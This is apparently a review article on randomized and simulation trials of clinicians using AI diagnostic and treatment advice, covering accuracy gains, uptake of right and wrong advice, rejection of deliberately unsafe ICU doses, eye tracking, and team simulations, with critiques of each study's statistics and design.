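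Seventy physicians took part between December 2024 and January 2025. Of these, 27 saw the model's analysis before giving their own, and 43 gave their own answers before seeing it. Average scores were 85% for those who saw the analysis first and 82% for those who answered first, compared with 75% for doctors using ordinary resources. The 3.0-point difference between the two orders had an interval from −1.7 to 7.6. The model alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results, so doctors using the model came fairly close to its score.

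The 75% is the average of the first answers from the 43 doctors who saw the AI second, not the score of a separate control group, so their gain includes any improvement from looking at the case again. On the final diagnosis and next steps, this group's scores rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The AI-second arrangement had another weakness. Doctors pasted their answers into the chatbot along with the case, and the model tended to repeat those answers despite instructions to disregard them. In a check of 29 cases from each group, the model's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first and in 3% when the model did. When the model repeats the doctor's answers, it offers little protection against the doctor's mistakes. Software could avoid this by running the model on the case alone and showing the result only after the doctor has answered.

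Everett and colleagues attribute the doctors' gains to the tailored workflow, because GPT-4 alone scored about the same in their trial as in the earlier one. A better model is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the trials also differed in other ways. In the later trial, a facilitator showed participants how to paste in the whole case and reminded them that the output could contain errors. No group used ordinary ChatGPT under the same conditions.

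Participants also had more experience with AI than those in Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, though the difference may be smaller than Everett and colleagues say. They report that first-time users fell from 32% in the earlier trial to 8% in theirs. But Goh and colleagues' participant table shows that eight of 50 participants, or 16%, had never used a language model. The 32% looks like the sum of the percentages for the two groups (20% and 12%).

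The two trials may also disagree less than their main results suggest. The interval in the first trial included benefits of up to 8 points, and the AI-second gain of 6.8 points falls within it.

### GPT-5 and difficult kidney cases

*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, the newest model in these diagnostic trials. Ninety-seven clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists and most of them in France, worked on up to ten complex cases. One group had no AI, while the other gave an answer, saw a suggestion that GPT-5 had generated beforehand, and could then revise their answer.

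Clinicians without AI had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases, clinicians with AI in 57.5%, and GPT-5 alone in 77.1%. But before they saw the AI's suggestion, clinicians in the AI group were right in only 25.4% of cases, well below the group without AI. This difference may be due to chance, or people may try less hard when they know help is coming. As a result, comparing the AI group's answers before and after the suggestion would show a gain of 32 points, while comparing the two groups shows a gain of 20. The same problem could have inflated the AI-second gain in the trial by Everett and colleagues, though the doctors' first answers in that trial were about as good as those of the control group in the earlier trial.

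GPT-5 was right in 178 cases where the clinician had started with a wrong answer, and clinicians corrected their answer in 85 of them (47.8%). Bentegeac and colleagues call the rest a failure of uptake. They also report that one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. The 69 appear to be all the initially correct answers in the AI group, including those where GPT-5 was right, so the share of clinicians who gave up a correct answer when GPT-5 contradicted it could be higher than one in 69.

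### Differences in design

The trials used different cases and scales, so their scores are hard to compare directly. One rough way round this is to ask how much of the gap between unaided doctors and the model disappeared when doctors used the model:

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
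| Pakistan trial, GPT-4o | 43% | 71% | about 83% | about 71% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% | 67–83% |
| Everett and colleagues, GPT-4, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% | 47–58% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% | 51% |

In the first trial, most doctors had to work out for themselves how to question the chatbot. In the others, they had either taken a course or got a full analysis of the case from software that the researchers had set up. This fits the idea that poor prompting held back the doctors in the first trial. But there are only four trials, and they also differed in the doctors' starting level, the cases and what the comparison group could use. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to an ordinary or a structured chatbot, with or without training, would test the idea much better.

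The comparison group's resources probably matter a lot. Doctors in the first trial could use the internet with or without GPT-4, so GPT-4 had to add something to what they could already find online. Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison group had no competing resources, which may have helped produce a positive result.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 13 Spanish family doctors interviewed simulated patients by voice. Their top three diagnoses included the right one in 74.6% of consultations when they had live suggestions from software built on GPT-4o, compared with 62.3% when they had neither the software nor any reference material. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the software.

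When that software's leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the doctor could see the suggestion and 38.8% of those where the doctor could not. The difference was not statistically significant, and 38.8% is surprisingly high for doctors who could not see the suggestion. Doctors and models often make the same mistake independently on hard cases, so a matching wrong answer is weak evidence that a doctor copied the AI.

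The scores for AI alone also need to be interpreted cautiously, because physicians had already gathered and summarised the facts in these cases, which is much of the work of diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models beat humans in only 33% of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues pooled trials of clinicians working with language models and found that the two together did not always outperform the model alone.

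### Sepsis cases where the AI's advice was usually poor

The model outscored the doctors in every diagnostic trial above that tested it alone, so doctors could have improved just by copying it. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested advice that was usually worse than the doctors' own judgement.

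The model, which is not a language model, finds 100 past patients similar to the current one, groups them by the treatment they received over the next four hours, and recommends the treatment whose recipients died least often. Each of the 12 possible treatments combines one of four fluid decisions (none, up to a litre, more than a litre, or drugs that remove fluid) with one of three vasopressor decisions (none, one drug or several).

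On the stored records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations had better estimated outcomes than the clinicians' treatments. The advantage disappeared in some groups of complex patients, such as those with abnormal results in many organ systems. One possible reason is that doctors usually withdraw vasopressors from recovering patients, which can make stopping treatment look safer than it is. The researchers matched patients by severity of illness, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

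The team then wrote up six complex cases from the same database. One described an 87-year-old woman with pneumonia, falling blood pressure and worsening lungs. She might need fluid for her circulation, but more fluid could make her breathing worse. Each case came with 14 to 16 treatment plans for the next four hours. Five intensive care specialists rated every plan from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help) without seeing the AI's output. The researchers called the top-rated plan or plans for each case "optimal".

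Between October and December 2025, 228 US critical care physicians each made decisions on four to six of these cases. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one format of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each physician received no advice on one randomly chosen case.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
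|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No advice format differed significantly from unaided decisions. The single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (odds ratio 1.69, p = 0.077 after correction for multiple comparisons). It clearly outperformed the format that listed options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, 95% confidence interval 1.39 to 3.12).

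Even that result depends somewhat on the method of analysis. The researchers had registered a plan to analyse the full seven-point ratings but later switched to counting optimal choices because the results were easier to interpret. In the registered analysis, the advantage of the single recommendation over the options to avoid was only just significant (p = 0.049), and its odds ratio against unaided decisions fell to 1.22, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.67. The evidence that any of this advice improved decisions is therefore weak.

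Sivaraman and colleagues estimated the last column of the table by sampling the unaided physicians' decisions that agreed with the advice. A rate of 31.8% is about what one would expect if the recommendation was optimal in two of the six cases. Physicians with no advice already reached 47.1%, so the gap between 31.8% and 56.3% does not measure how much the advice helped. A test of the model alone would have misled anyone who assumed that physicians follow advice, because they would have predicted a fall from 47% to 32% that did not occur.

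The researchers had expected looser advice to protect physicians' own reasoning, so the ranking of the formats surprised them. Physicians shown options to consider chose a listed plan 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for unaided physicians. Their shift towards the list was not significantly larger when the list was good than when it was poor. When the options to avoid included a good plan, the share of physicians choosing any plan on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In comments, 23 physicians shown options to avoid wrote that they would rather hear what to do than what not to do.

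### Choices next to the recommendation

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment only 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without advice. To see what the others did, the researchers placed the plans on a grid of fluid against vasopressors. A plan is "adjacent" to the recommendation if it matches on one drug decision and is one step away on the other. If the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, for example, then up to a litre of fluid with one vasopressor and no fluid with no vasopressor are both adjacent. More than a litre of fluid with one vasopressor is not, because both decisions differ.

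When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose plans adjacent to it 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% unaided (p = 0.09). When it was good, adjacent choices fell from 48.7% unaided to 21.3% with the advice, presumably because many physicians switched to the recommended plan. With poor recommendations, adjacent plans were far more likely to be optimal than plans further away.

In one case, a 63-year-old woman had a kidney infection and very low blood pressure. The share of physicians who chose to give fluid and start a vasopressor only if she did not respond was 24 percentage points higher among those who saw the AI's recommendation than among those who did not. The AI could not have recommended this plan, because none of the 12 treatments it could recommend was conditional.

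Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. They think an unexpected recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient and move partway towards it, much like the "negotiating" found in their 2023 think-aloud study. Seven physicians, five of whom had seen the single recommendation, wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

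Physicians may instead tend to move part of the way towards any recommendation, and in these cases the best plans happened to lie next to the poor recommendations. If the best plans had been on the other side of the grid, the same habit would have made decisions worse. Consistent with this, physicians did not switch to the recommended plan itself significantly more often when it was good than when it was poor. The team added the analysis of adjacent choices after collecting the data, and six cases are too few to show which explanation is right. A new set of cases with some of the best plans far from the AI's recommendation could test this directly.

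### How quickly the results date

Most of these trials were out of date by the time they were published. The American trial collected its data in late 2023 and was published in October 2024. The study of simulated consultations in Spain was published in September 2026 but used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making*, a trial of 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, also used GPT-4o and found that physicians performed better with it. Even GPT-5, which the kidney trial used, now has several successors.

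Scores for AI alone go out of date fastest, because a newer model changes how often the advice is right. The way people use advice may change more slowly, and it can limit how much a better model helps. In the kidney trial, clinicians started with the right diagnosis 25.4% of the time and corrected 47.8% of their errors when GPT-5 was right. With GPT-5's advice, they reached 57.5%. If GPT-5 had been right every time and clinicians had responded in the same way, they would have reached about 61% (25.4% + 74.6% × 47.8%), which is less than four points higher.

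That calculation assumes clinicians wouldn't come to trust a perfect model more, but they probably would. More trust would lead them to correct more of their own errors, but they might also check the advice less and miss the few errors a nearly perfect model still made. Findings about how clinicians use AI advice are therefore likely to stay valid longer than accuracy scores, though not indefinitely.

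The sepsis results may also become outdated more slowly. Sivaraman and colleagues argue that even better models trained on more data could fail on complex patients, because the signs doctors routinely record are poor predictors of death. The 31.8% figure for always following the recommendation still applies only to their model and six cases.

Researchers can keep their results useful for longer by reporting separately how clinicians respond to right and wrong advice. Readers can then combine those rates with a newer model's accuracy to roughly estimate its effect on decisions, without waiting for another trial. Average scores alone, like the 76% and 74% in the first trial, do not allow this estimate.

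## Single clinicians in a simulated intensive care unit

In a simulation at Imperial College London that Festor and colleagues reported in 2025, doctors could listen to the patient's chest and sometimes had to deal with a nurse who disagreed, neither of which is possible with a written case. The 38 intensive care physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe doses that a supposed AI recommended. How reassuring this is depends on how obvious the errors were and on exactly what the researchers asked.

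### The room and the order of events

The mannequin could simulate breathing, speech and a pulse, and the team set its lung sounds and heart rate differently for each patient. The bedside monitor had working alarms. Physicians could read a handover note and a paper chart of observations and blood results. The same researcher played the nurse every time and gave standard answers to questions. A colleague sat out of sight and wrote down the physician's decisions.

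Each physician saw six patients, as on a ward round. After examining each patient, they gave hourly rates for fluid and noradrenaline, rated their confidence from 1 to 10, and said whether they wanted help from a senior colleague (or a second opinion, if they were senior themselves). A large television beside the bed then displayed the AI's doses with four explanations. The physician said how far they agreed with the AI's doses, then answered the questions about doses, confidence and help again. Finally, they said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. The team asked this separately because a doctor can disagree with a dose without thinking it dangerous.

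The study had 228 trials, 152 with safe advice and 76 with unsafe advice. The researchers allowed about seven minutes for each. In the same group's earlier study of this decision, by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors at a computer needed only about 80 seconds per patient, which gives a rough idea of how much time the extra realism adds.

### The six patients

*Evaluating the Human Safety Net* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the study, gives the details of all six invented patients. Each pair of doses in the table shows fluid in ml per hour, then noradrenaline in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

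| Patient | Cause of sepsis | Blood pressure | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 50 | Pneumonia | 78/42 | 900; 0 | 40; 0 |
| Woman, 84 | Urinary infection | 84/50 | 70; 0.09 | 5; 0.75 |
| Woman, 42 | New infection after eight days in intensive care with COVID-19 | 90/58 | 50; 0.04 | 100; 0.54 |
| Man, 63 | Perforated bowel, after surgery | 100/70 | 236; 0.38 | 20; 0 |
| Woman, 33 | Infected, leaking heart valves | 103/38 | 30; 0.02 | 278; 0.47 |
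| Man, 29 | Necrotising fasciitis (a fast-spreading infection of deep tissue) | 89/53 | 0; 0.19 | 377; 0.02 |

Most of these errors are hard to miss. The 63-year-old was already on noradrenaline at 0.34, and the unsafe advice was to stop it completely. The woman with leaking heart valves would have received more than 20 times the safe dose, which would have made her heart pump against more resistance and driven more fluid into her lungs. Festor and colleagues describe her blood pressure as elevated, but 103/38 gives a low average pressure, and the danger came from her valves.

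The team based its idea of an unsafe dose on the four hazards that Festor and colleagues had defined for their 2022 database study. However, none of the six unsafe doses would count as unsafe under that study's numerical limits. The rule on excessive vasopressors, for example, requires a dose above 0.65 and an average blood pressure above 95. The 84-year-old's unsafe dose was 0.75, but her average pressure was about 61. The dose could still be unsafe, because the rules were designed for searching millions of measurements and didn't cover every danger. The label "unsafe" therefore rested on the judgement of the team and of the specialists who tried out the cases.

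The case of the man with pneumonia is the least clear-cut. His average blood pressure was about 54, and the unsafe advice was to give him very little fluid and no vasopressor. In the 2022 database, human clinicians gave no vasopressor and even less fluid than this in 54% of recorded decisions about patients with an average pressure below 55. Festor and colleagues suspected that those clinicians were tolerating low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. This man was sicker, breathing 38 times a minute and passing hardly any urine, but a doctor used to tolerating low pressure might not have seen the advised dose as an emergency. The study doesn't report a stopping rate for each patient, so it's unclear whether physicians were less likely to stop advice to give too little than advice to give too much.

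### How well physicians told safe advice from unsafe

The abstract of the 2025 paper gives a more striking result than 83%: "92% of clinicians rejected unsafe AI recommendations vs 29% of safe ones". The 92% includes trials in which the physician either stopped the unsafe dose or asked for senior help, while the 29% includes only trials in which the physician stopped the safe dose. Both figures are percentages of trials, not of clinicians.

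In the like-for-like comparison, physicians rejected 83% of unsafe doses and 29% of safe ones. They therefore accepted 71% of safe doses and 17% of unsafe ones, which gives a d′ (the measure of how well people tell good advice from bad) of about 1.5. Using the pair of figures in the abstract would raise it to 2.0.

One could instead count a request for help as a rejection for both safe and unsafe advice. The paper doesn't report the resulting rejection rate for safe advice, but it must be between 36% and 65%, because physicians stopped 29% of the safe doses and asked for help after 36% of them. The rate is 36% if everyone who stopped a safe dose also asked for help, and 65% if nobody did both.

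| What counts as rejection | Unsafe advice | Safe advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the dose | 83% | 29% | 1.5 |
| Stopping or asking for help (unsafe advice only), as in the abstract | 92% | 29% | 2.0 |
| Stopping or asking for help, for all advice | 92% | 36–65% | 1.0–1.8 |

If stopping and asking for help were independent, the combined share for safe advice would be about 55% and d′ about 1.3. Counting requests for help consistently might therefore make physicians look worse at telling the two kinds of advice apart. The team has put its data online, so anyone could check this.

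The physicians also stopped about 44 safe doses, roughly 41% of all the doses they stopped. That share would be much higher with a tool that made fewer mistakes. Even if many of these refusals were reasonable, a hospital that wanted to automate dosing would have to accept them.

Experience made little visible difference. Physicians with less than five years in intensive care stopped 79% of unsafe doses and more senior physicians stopped 83%, a gap well within the margin of error.

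### Stopping a dose and still moving towards it

Physicians changed at least one of their doses in 46% of trials after seeing the advice, though they might have made some of these changes without it.

After safe advice, the average shift was 80 ml an hour for fluid and 0.01 for noradrenaline. After unsafe advice, it was 40 ml an hour and 0.08. In the part of the sample with eye-tracking data, physicians' first noradrenaline doses differed from the group average by only 0.04, so the shift after unsafe advice was about twice as large as the usual disagreement between colleagues. A doctor can refuse to let a machine give 0.75 and still settle on 0.20 after planning 0.10, which would count as a success on the question about stopping.

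Festor and colleagues examined which physicians changed their doses in response to the advice. For the 84-year-old with the urinary infection, unsafe advice clearly affected the noradrenaline doses of the group as a whole, but the effect seemed to disappear among physicians who had not asked for help. Festor and colleagues conclude that the physicians most influenced by unsafe advice tend to be the ones who ask for help. However, only about 13 physicians saw unsafe advice for any one patient, and excluding those who asked for help leaves even fewer.

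### Asking a senior as a safeguard

Physicians wanted help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, 57% after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice. The rise after unsafe advice was statistically significant, as was the difference between unsafe and safe advice, but the drop after safe advice was not. As one would hope, unsafe advice made physicians less willing to decide alone.

Converted back into trials, the percentages mean that physicians stopped 63 of the 76 unsafe doses and let 13 through. If the 92% counts requests for help made after the advice, physicians asked for help in seven of those 13, leaving six in which a dangerous dose would have gone ahead without anyone else looking at it.

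Physicians who let the unsafe dose through asked for help in 7 of 13 trials (54%), and those who stopped it asked in 36 of 63 (57%). So the physicians who most needed help were no more likely to ask for it. Physicians asked when a case made them uneasy, and those about to make a mistake were not noticeably more uneasy than the rest.

Festor and colleagues assume that a senior would most likely have rejected the unsafe dose, but the study didn't test this because no senior ever came. The senior physicians who took part stopped 83% of unsafe doses. A consultant who did equally well on the seven escalated doses would catch about six, bringing the total stopped to roughly 91%. The consultant might catch fewer, though, because one doctor had already failed to stop these doses, and because a consultant who hears "the AI suggests 0.75" over the phone may know less about the patient than the person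 at the bedside.

Asking for help was also easier in the simulation than in practice. A physician in the suite only had to say yes to a question, whereas a junior doctor at night has to wake someone up and explain why. Juniors wanted help much more often than seniors (70% compared with 28%), so this difference matters most for them. The paper suggests that some tools may suit junior clinicians only if senior advice is available. That seems sensible, and a hospital could check it by measuring how often juniors actually call.

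The extra workload looks modest. Across both kinds of trial, physicians wanted help about 98 times after the advice, up from about 91 before it. The main change was in which cases they wanted help with.

### The nurse who argued back

In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse had three scripted attempts to change the physician's answer about whether to stop the AI's dose. The paper's abstract instead describes this as an attempt to change the physician's own dose.

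In the preprint's scripts, the nurse argued against whatever the physician had decided. If the physician had decided to stop the unsafe dose, the nurse first asked, "But hasn't this AI seen thousands more patients than we have?" The nurse then asked what the point of new technology was if the hospital didn't use it, and how exposed the staff would be if the family found out they had gone against the AI. If the physician had decided to let the dose through, the nurse said that nobody knew whether the AI had ever seen a patient like this one, that nobody really understood how it worked, and that the family might ask why staff had followed a computer.

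Of the 38 physicians, 36 kept their answer after the challenge. The other two, both junior, had planned to stop the unsafe dose but now accepted it. The order of events suggests that the 83% reflects answers given before the challenge. If so, the final figure was 61 of 76, or 80%.

The overall 5% rate of physicians changing their minds combines two different situations. If physicians rejected the dangerous dose at the usual rate of 83% in these trials, about 31 or 32 of them then heard arguments for it, and two gave in. The other six or seven had accepted the dose and heard good reasons to reconsider, but none changed their minds. That is too few people to conclude that a nurse's warning is useless, since a warning that worked a third of the time could still fail with all six by chance. This result is still the more worrying of the two, because hospitals rely on nurses to catch doctors' mistakes.

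The paper's confidence interval for the share of physicians who do not change their minds runs from 87% to 103%, but a share cannot exceed 100%. The approximation used to calculate it is unreliable when nearly everyone gives the same answer. An exact method gives an interval of about 1% to 18% for the share who do change their minds.

A scripted nurse is probably easier to resist than a real one. The physicians had spent most of an hour with someone who gave only standard answers, and the three objections in a row may have sounded like part of the test. Real nurses can support their objections with facts about the patient. In most units they also have more control over these drugs, because the doctor sets a target, such as a blood pressure, and the nurse adjusts the dose to reach it. On the other hand, the actor could object three times without fear of annoying a consultant.

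Festor and colleagues think a short briefing on the tool's benefits, its limits and the legal position would have prevented the two changes of mind, but they didn't test such a briefing.

### Following the physicians' eyes

The physicians wore glasses with three cameras, one pointing at the room and two at their eyes. Software found the pupils and worked out where in the room camera's picture the wearer was looking. Physicians carried the recording laptop in a small rucksack so they could walk around. Printed tags similar to QR codes marked the chart, the monitor, the mannequin, the AI's screen and the four explanations on it. The researchers counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one spot.

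Before starting, each physician looked at a series of markers on a laptop and then on a television one and two metres away, so that the software could match eye positions to places. Only 19 of the 38 had usable data. For the others, the glasses could not find the pupils, the calibration failed or the connection dropped. Six of the 19 were senior, compared with 55% of all participants, so usable data came from about 6 of 21 seniors and 13 of 17 juniors. This suggests that the losses biased the sample, although Festor and colleagues say there was no evidence that they did. The gaze results therefore mostly describe junior doctors.

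In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) found that physicians made an average of 962 fixations on the AI's screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe, a difference of 37% (p = 0.002). They may have looked more because they noticed that something was odd.

Longer recordings may explain part of this. Half the unsafe trials, but none of the safe ones, included the nurse's challenge, in which someone stood by the bed and talked about the AI. If recording continued during the challenge, physicians had more time to look at the screen in the unsafe trials. Neither paper reports whether it did.

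### Explanations and the patient's data

The four explanations showed how much better the model rated its recommended dose than the alternatives, how the dose was predicted to affect the risk of death, the five patient features that mattered most, and the three past cases that had most influenced the model. Researchers often hope that explanations will help doctors spot bad recommendations, but explanations can only do this if doctors read them when the advice looks wrong.

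Each explanation drew an average of 75 fixations with safe advice and 94 with unsafe advice, an increase of 25%. If these are averages for each of the four explanations, the explanations account for nearly a third of the extra looking at the screen. The difference was not statistically significant, and both papers emphasise that unsafe advice did not draw clearly more attention to the explanations. But Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that the sample was too small to detect a difference here, so it remains unknown whether there was one. Reading more closely might not have helped, because the explanations were the same whether the dose was safe or unsafe.

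Physicians' ratings did not match how much they had looked at any of the four explanations. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated explanations in general at 3.2 but the past cases at only 1.4.

Physicians did not look at the monitor or the chart significantly more after an unsafe recommendation than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues see this as no outward sign that physicians tried to "debug" the advice. It could also mean that the physicians didn't need to look again. They had examined the patient a minute or two earlier and had just committed to a dose, and a physician can tell that 0.75 is a high dose of noradrenaline without rereading the chart.

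### What gaze reveals about thought

Gaze is good evidence of what a person has had the chance to read. A physician who never looked at an explanation can't have used it, and a questionnaire would not reliably reveal that. Gaze is much weaker evidence of what the person thought of the material. Someone may look at a number for a long time because they are alarmed, confused or slowly becoming convinced.

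The study's two measures of attention, fixations and blink rate, gave conflicting results. The physicians' fixations suggested that the AI's screen held their attention, particularly when the advice was unsafe. But people usually blink less when they concentrate, and the physicians blinked about 20 times a minute while looking at the AI's screen, compared with about 6 while looking at the paper chart. By this measure, they concentrated on the screen less than on anything else in the room. The difference in blinking might be due to the small print on the chart and the large print on the screen, but in that case neither measure reflects attention alone.

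Gaze tracking can also miss what physicians learn through other senses, since a doctor listening to a chest may well be looking elsewhere. Physicians looked at the monitor about 12 times as much as chance would predict, and at the mannequin hardly more than chance, after adjusting for how much of their view each object filled.

Most importantly for safety, neither fixations nor blinking was strongly linked to how far a physician moved towards the AI's dose in this sample of 19. Nagendran and colleagues had hoped that eye movements might identify the doctors most open to influence, so that a tool could adapt to them.

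### How far the result reassures

Festor and colleagues conclude that bedside clinicians appropriately reject "the vast majority" of unsafe recommendations. The evidence supports this for the doses in the table above, in the simulated unit. Several features of the study's design made unsafe recommendations easier to reject than they would be on a real unit.

The size of the errors matters most. Sivaraman and colleagues, who used a real model's imperfect advice on complex sepsis cases, report that physicians adapted and improved weak recommendations. This is somewhat reassuring about subtler errors, but those physicians chose a plan from a list and never had to stop a dangerous dose, so their trial gives no figure comparable to the 83%. A d′ of 1.5 may be too high to expect when the bad advice looks plausible.

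The physicians also had good reason to be wary, because they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on new patients. According to the study's registration, Imperial College London's *Impact and Safety of AI in Decision Making in the ICU*, the investigators described it this way so that unsafe suggestions would be possible. Before entering the suite, each physician filled in a questionnaire that asked whether they agreed that doctors who trust AI too much will miss its errors and that patients will be harmed. They then had to say six times whether they would stop the AI, whereas a doctor using an approved product on a ward round gets neither kind of prompt.

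The doctors also had only one patient in the room and no time limit for decisions. The same doctor, glancing at a dose of 0.47 during a phone call, could plausibly misread it as 0.047, though the study can't show how often that would happen.

The effect of having only one decision per patient is harder to predict. In a real unit, a doctor who accepts too much noradrenaline will see the blood pressure climb within minutes and can lower the dose, so a single accepted error in the simulation overstates the harm. But the AI would make a new recommendation every hour, and a doctor who has seen 30 sensible ones may not check the next carefully. Physicians in the suite were also limited to changing the two drugs, although the urgent question for the man with the spreading infection was how soon a surgeon could operate.

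All the physicians came to one simulation centre, and the team recruited them through convenience sampling and advertisements to a single group of London hospitals. A fifth had been involved in AI research. Imperial is also where the AI Clinician was developed, and although the investigators planned not to name it, some participants may have guessed what kind of tool it was. It is unclear whether this made them more trusting or more suspicious. The investigators had planned to compare physicians with positive and negative attitudes to AI, but the 2025 paper doesn't report this comparison. It reports only that previous experience with AI made no difference to the main results.

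Researchers could measure the effect of the briefing at low cost by telling half the physicians that the tool had never had a prospective test and the other half that it had passed one, while keeping everything else the same. If the second group stopped far fewer than 83% of the unsafe doses, a hospital would know that a good trial result can make doctors less careful.

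## Teams, emergencies and simulation on the ward

In the Imperial College study, one physician read the AI's screen and made every decision, and the only colleague at the bedside followed a script. In a real emergency, several people share the work. One may type the patient's results into the tool while another reads its advice aloud, a doctor decides, and a nurse prepares the drug. Correct advice can still arrive too late, reach the wrong person or distract someone from the patient. Researchers have to test a whole team to observe these problems.

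Few studies have tested AI with clinical teams in simulated emergencies. *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a systematic review, includes six studies of AI during resuscitation itself, on tasks such as classifying heart rhythms and predicting whether a shock will work. Shaikh and Eppich (2026) complain in *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* that simulation still treats AI as a tool within the scenario, although adding it to a team changes how people communicate.

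### Trauma teams with a laptop

A small Finnish trial supports that complaint. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, Gustafsson, Lehtonen-Smeds and Pakkasjärvi (2026) randomly assigned eight teams of final-year students to manage simulated injuries with or without ChatGPT (4o mini). The 41 students worked through 18 tasks, such as placing a chest tube in a model and naming the complications of surgery on a broken shin. The four teams with ChatGPT were not told how to use it, and all of them wrote to it in Finnish.

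Across all tasks, teams without ChatGPT gave 67 correct answers out of 72 (93%) and teams with it gave 60 out of 72 (83%). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06), and average response times were similar. All 12 errors in the ChatGPT group came from three tasks that every team in the group got wrong. In one, teams had to say when a patient with a chest drain needs open chest surgery, and all four teams without ChatGPT got it right. The chatbot may have given every team the same wrong answer, but the researchers did not save the conversations that would show whether it did.

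The session leaders noticed that students with ChatGPT talked less. They often turned to the laptop or read ChatGPT's answer in silence, and deferred to it without much discussion. Gustafsson and colleagues think this reading replaced discussion, which would explain why the teams were no slower overall. Losing that discussion could matter a great deal for safety, because when a student proposes a wrong treatment aloud, the others can object.

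On a teamwork scale from 1 to 5, the teams without ChatGPT scored 5, 5, 5 and 5, and the teams with it scored 3, 3, 4 and 5 (p = 0.08). With only four teams in each group, the p-value would have been about 0.03 even if every team without ChatGPT had outscored every team with it, so the trial had little chance of proving a difference. The session leaders who gave the scores could see the laptop, and nobody had validated the scale. The researchers registered the trial on 15 April 2025, the day it ended, so readers can't tell from the registration which comparisons they had planned in advance.

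The model was small and free, and writing in Finnish probably made its answers worse. A current model would make fewer mistakes, but students might still stop talking to read its answers.

### Twelve specialists and a chatbot

Monzani, Barra and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, tested a chatbot with much more experienced clinicians. Twelve expert paediatric diabetes doctors each led a team through the same high-fidelity simulation of a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Treatment depends on carefully timed fluids, insulin and potassium. Throughout the simulation, each team could consult a GPT-4 chatbot equipped with treatment guidelines and a calculator.

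Afterwards, the doctors filled in the User Experience Questionnaire, which scores a product from −3 to +3 on several qualities:

| Quality | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +1.4 | +0.8 to +2.0 |
| Attractiveness | −0.9 | −1.3 to −0.5 |
| Clarity | −1.05 | −1.5 to −0.6 |
| Dependability | −1.1 | −1.5 to −0.7 |
| Efficiency | −1.2 | −1.6 to −0.8 |

Scores below −0.8 count as negative. All four poor averages are below that threshold, but every interval reaches or extends above it. The doctors clearly disliked the chatbot, but how strongly is less certain because there were only 12 of them.

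In the debriefings, the doctors explained that the chatbot's answers reflected the guidelines but were long and took little account of the particular child, so they had to filter and check them at the busiest moments. The chatbot couldn't see the child's breathing or hear what a parent said. It also needed a steady stream of accurate, timed data, and Monzani and colleagues argue that a team skilled enough to provide this could manage the case without help.

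Monzani and colleagues conclude that the AI "paradoxically increased" cognitive load, the mental effort a task demands. They base this on what the doctors said when asked about mental load. The study can't establish an increase, because no team worked without the chatbot and the doctors completed no workload scale. The study also set out to assess performance, but the article gives no treatment times, doses or error counts, so readers can't tell whether the chatbot made care slower, safer or both.

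The choice of participants also limits the conclusion. All 12 belonged to the working group on Italy's guidelines for this condition in children, so they were probably among the doctors with the least need for a chatbot that recites guidelines. A junior doctor in a small hospital might find the same answers useful, or might fail to notice when they were wrong. The article's subtitle says that AI is not ready to lead the treatment of ketoacidosis, but the study didn't test this, because a human led every team.

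Monzani and colleagues say that an AI can't tell whether a surprisingly low potassium reading is real or comes from a sample in which blood cells have burst. The effect is actually the reverse, because burst cells release potassium, which would raise the reading and could hide a dangerously low level. The broader point still holds, because somebody in the room has to know which results to doubt.

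The chatbot may well still have added to the doctors' workload, since typing and reading take attention away from a sick child. To test this, researchers could randomly assign teams to the chatbot or a printed guideline, have both groups rate their workload on the same scale, and time the first fluids and insulin.

### Time to treatment in a simulated cardiac arrest

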